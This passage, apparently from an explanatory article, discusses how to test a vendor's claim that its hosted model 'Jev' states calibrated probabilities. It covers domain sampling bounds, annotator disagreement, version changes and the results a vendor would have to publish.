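The other simulations cover peer review and loan defaults. Dai and colleagues measure error as the extra log-loss compared with reporting the exact probability. A model that states 0.55 when the true probability is 0.24 has an error of about 0.20. In the peer review simulation, Jev's average error was 0.248 without example cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.199. With 50 labelled examples in the request, Jev's error fell to 0.203 and Luna's rose to 0.411.

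The result without examples is closest to TypeSafe's claim, but it is a harsh test because no model can infer the acceptance rule of an invented conference without them. Simulations are more useful for checking whether a measurement method works. Testing the claim requires real cases, because the simulated memos come from fixed templates.

### How many domains it takes

Suppose a tester draws 20 domains at random and the model passes in all of them. If the model would fail in a share f of all domains, the chance of 20 passes is (1 − f)²⁰, which is 5% when f is about 14%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of domains where the model would fail is therefore about 14%, or one in seven. With ten domains and no failures, the limit is 26%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 domains without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single failure among 20 raises the limit from 14% to about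 22%.

At 384 labels per cell, 59 domains would require about 340,000 labels. Testing more domains less precisely is probably better, because Jev's calibration varies so much between tasks. At 100 labels per cell, 59 domains would require 88,500 labels. The margin of error at 0.90 would be about six points, which is small enough to detect errors as large as those on emotions or financial news.

All of these limits assume a random draw. Passing on 59 datasets that the vendor selected says little about a customer's domain.

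### When people disagree about the answer

Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of calling a certain kind of ticket "frustrated". If one randomly chosen annotator labels each ticket, a stated probability of 0.70 is calibrated. If the label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, "frustrated" wins 78% of the time, and with five annotators it wins 84% of the time. Changing only the labeling rule therefore makes the same 0.70 eight or fourteen points too low.

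Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, define calibration against the label of a randomly chosen annotator, so 70% of answers with a stated probability of 0.70 should match that label. In a small simulation, they fitted a temperature on majority-vote labels instead. Annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, so the majority label for that group was always the same. The fitted temperature reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against individual annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%, because it made the model more certain about cases on which people disagree.

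This definition doesn't require several labels per case. If N labels are available and each case gets m of them, the variance of the measured frequency is

[m · Var(π) + E(π(1 − π))] / N

where π is the share of annotators who would give the answer in question. The variance is lowest at m = 1, so it is best to label as many different cases as possible once each. Tao and colleagues similarly found that one randomly drawn annotation per case was enough to fit a temperature.

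A smaller sample with two labels per case is still useful because it can distinguish two meanings of a stated 0.70. Annotators could split 70 to 30 on every ticket, or they could all say yes to 70% of the tickets and no to the rest. Two annotators would agree 58% of the time in the first situation and always in the second. A company would want a person to read the tickets in the second situation, because a closer reading settles the answer, but one more opinion would add little in the first.

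*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their answers is itself the ground truth. This makes sense for frustration, which is defined only by how people judge it. It is less convincing for whether a skin lesion is malignant, which a laboratory test could settle. If half of all dermatologists call a lesion malignant, the probability that it is malignant may still be far from 0.5. When an outcome exists, testers should measure calibration against it. Otherwise, they should name the group of people whose answers the model is supposed to predict.

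Disagreement between groups limits how tight the bound can be. If two equally qualified teams differ by ten points in how often they call the same tickets urgent, no bound below five points can hold for both. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of this difference more precise but wouldn't reduce the difference. Leaving out the disputed tickets doesn't help either, because customers will still send tickets like them.

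### Changes of model version

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a statistical paper on automated data analysis, treats a hosted model as a new version whenever its provider updates it, even if the name stays the same. For this reason, Rafe and Das requested version 1.13.0 by number instead of "jev-latest".

A new version of a model can improve in one domain and get worse in another. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev 1.13 and 1.14 on 15 medical datasets. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 61.6% to 62.3%, but it rose from 35.9% to 39.4% on physiological measurements and fell from 55.9% to 54.4% on triage. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and the figures measure accuracy, not calibration. But if accuracy changes by three points while the stated probabilities stay the same, the calibration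 error can change by as much.

A fixed set of check items can detect changes in a model's answers between sessions. Sharma and colleagues sent the same 200 items to Jev at the start of each session and compared the answers with those from the last accepted run. They would have kept results from before and after a change separate, but they detected no changes.

Such a comparison has to allow for Jev's normal variation. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) repeated 1,273 questions with Jev 1.13. The probability of the chosen answer stayed the same for 54% of them and changed by 0.015 on average, but it changed by 0.06 or more for one question in twenty. A shift of 0.02 in the average over 200 items is therefore probably a cause for concern, even though a change of 0.06 on one item is not. *Does a Hosted Decision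 Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* made this comparison at the end of its run. The average change in log-odds was 0.115, about the same as the 0.119 between ordinary repeats.

If the model's probabilities on the check items haven't changed, neither has its calibration error on those items. If they have changed, the company can recompute the error with the labels it already has. A set of 200 items spread over ten domains has only 20 per domain, so it can show that the model has changed but not which domains have become less well calibrated. Each important domain needs its own labelled set. Some of the items should stay secret so that a vendor can't train on them, deliberately or not.

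### What a vendor would have to publish

Medical device developers can do part of this work with Calzone, a Python library the FDA added to its catalog in May 2026. It computes the ECE and the calibration slope and intercept, with confidence intervals, and runs several statistical tests. It can also adjust for prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. If half the patients in a balanced test set are ill, but only 5% are in practice, the adjustment shows how much of the calibration error comes from that difference.

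A vendor of decision models could report calibration error both with and without adjusting the probabilities for the local base rate. A small error after adjustment would mean that customers who know their base rate can correct the probabilities themselves. It wouldn't support a claim that the model is calibrated without local data, because the adjustment uses the local base rate.

TypeSafe would also have to publish a list of domains and how it chose them, which would serve the same purpose as a medical device's statement of intended use. Customers would need the exact model version, the test dates, the wording and options of every question, and the source of the labels, including how often labellers disagreed. The results should include every cell that failed, the number of labels in each cell, and the error a perfectly calibrated model would show. They should also give the accuracy and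 Brier score for each domain, to compare with those of a constant forecast.

TypeSafe could also publish the individual probabilities and labels, as far as privacy allows, so that others could recompute the results with different bands. It would have to announce each new version in advance and keep the old one available long enough for customers to run their check items on both.
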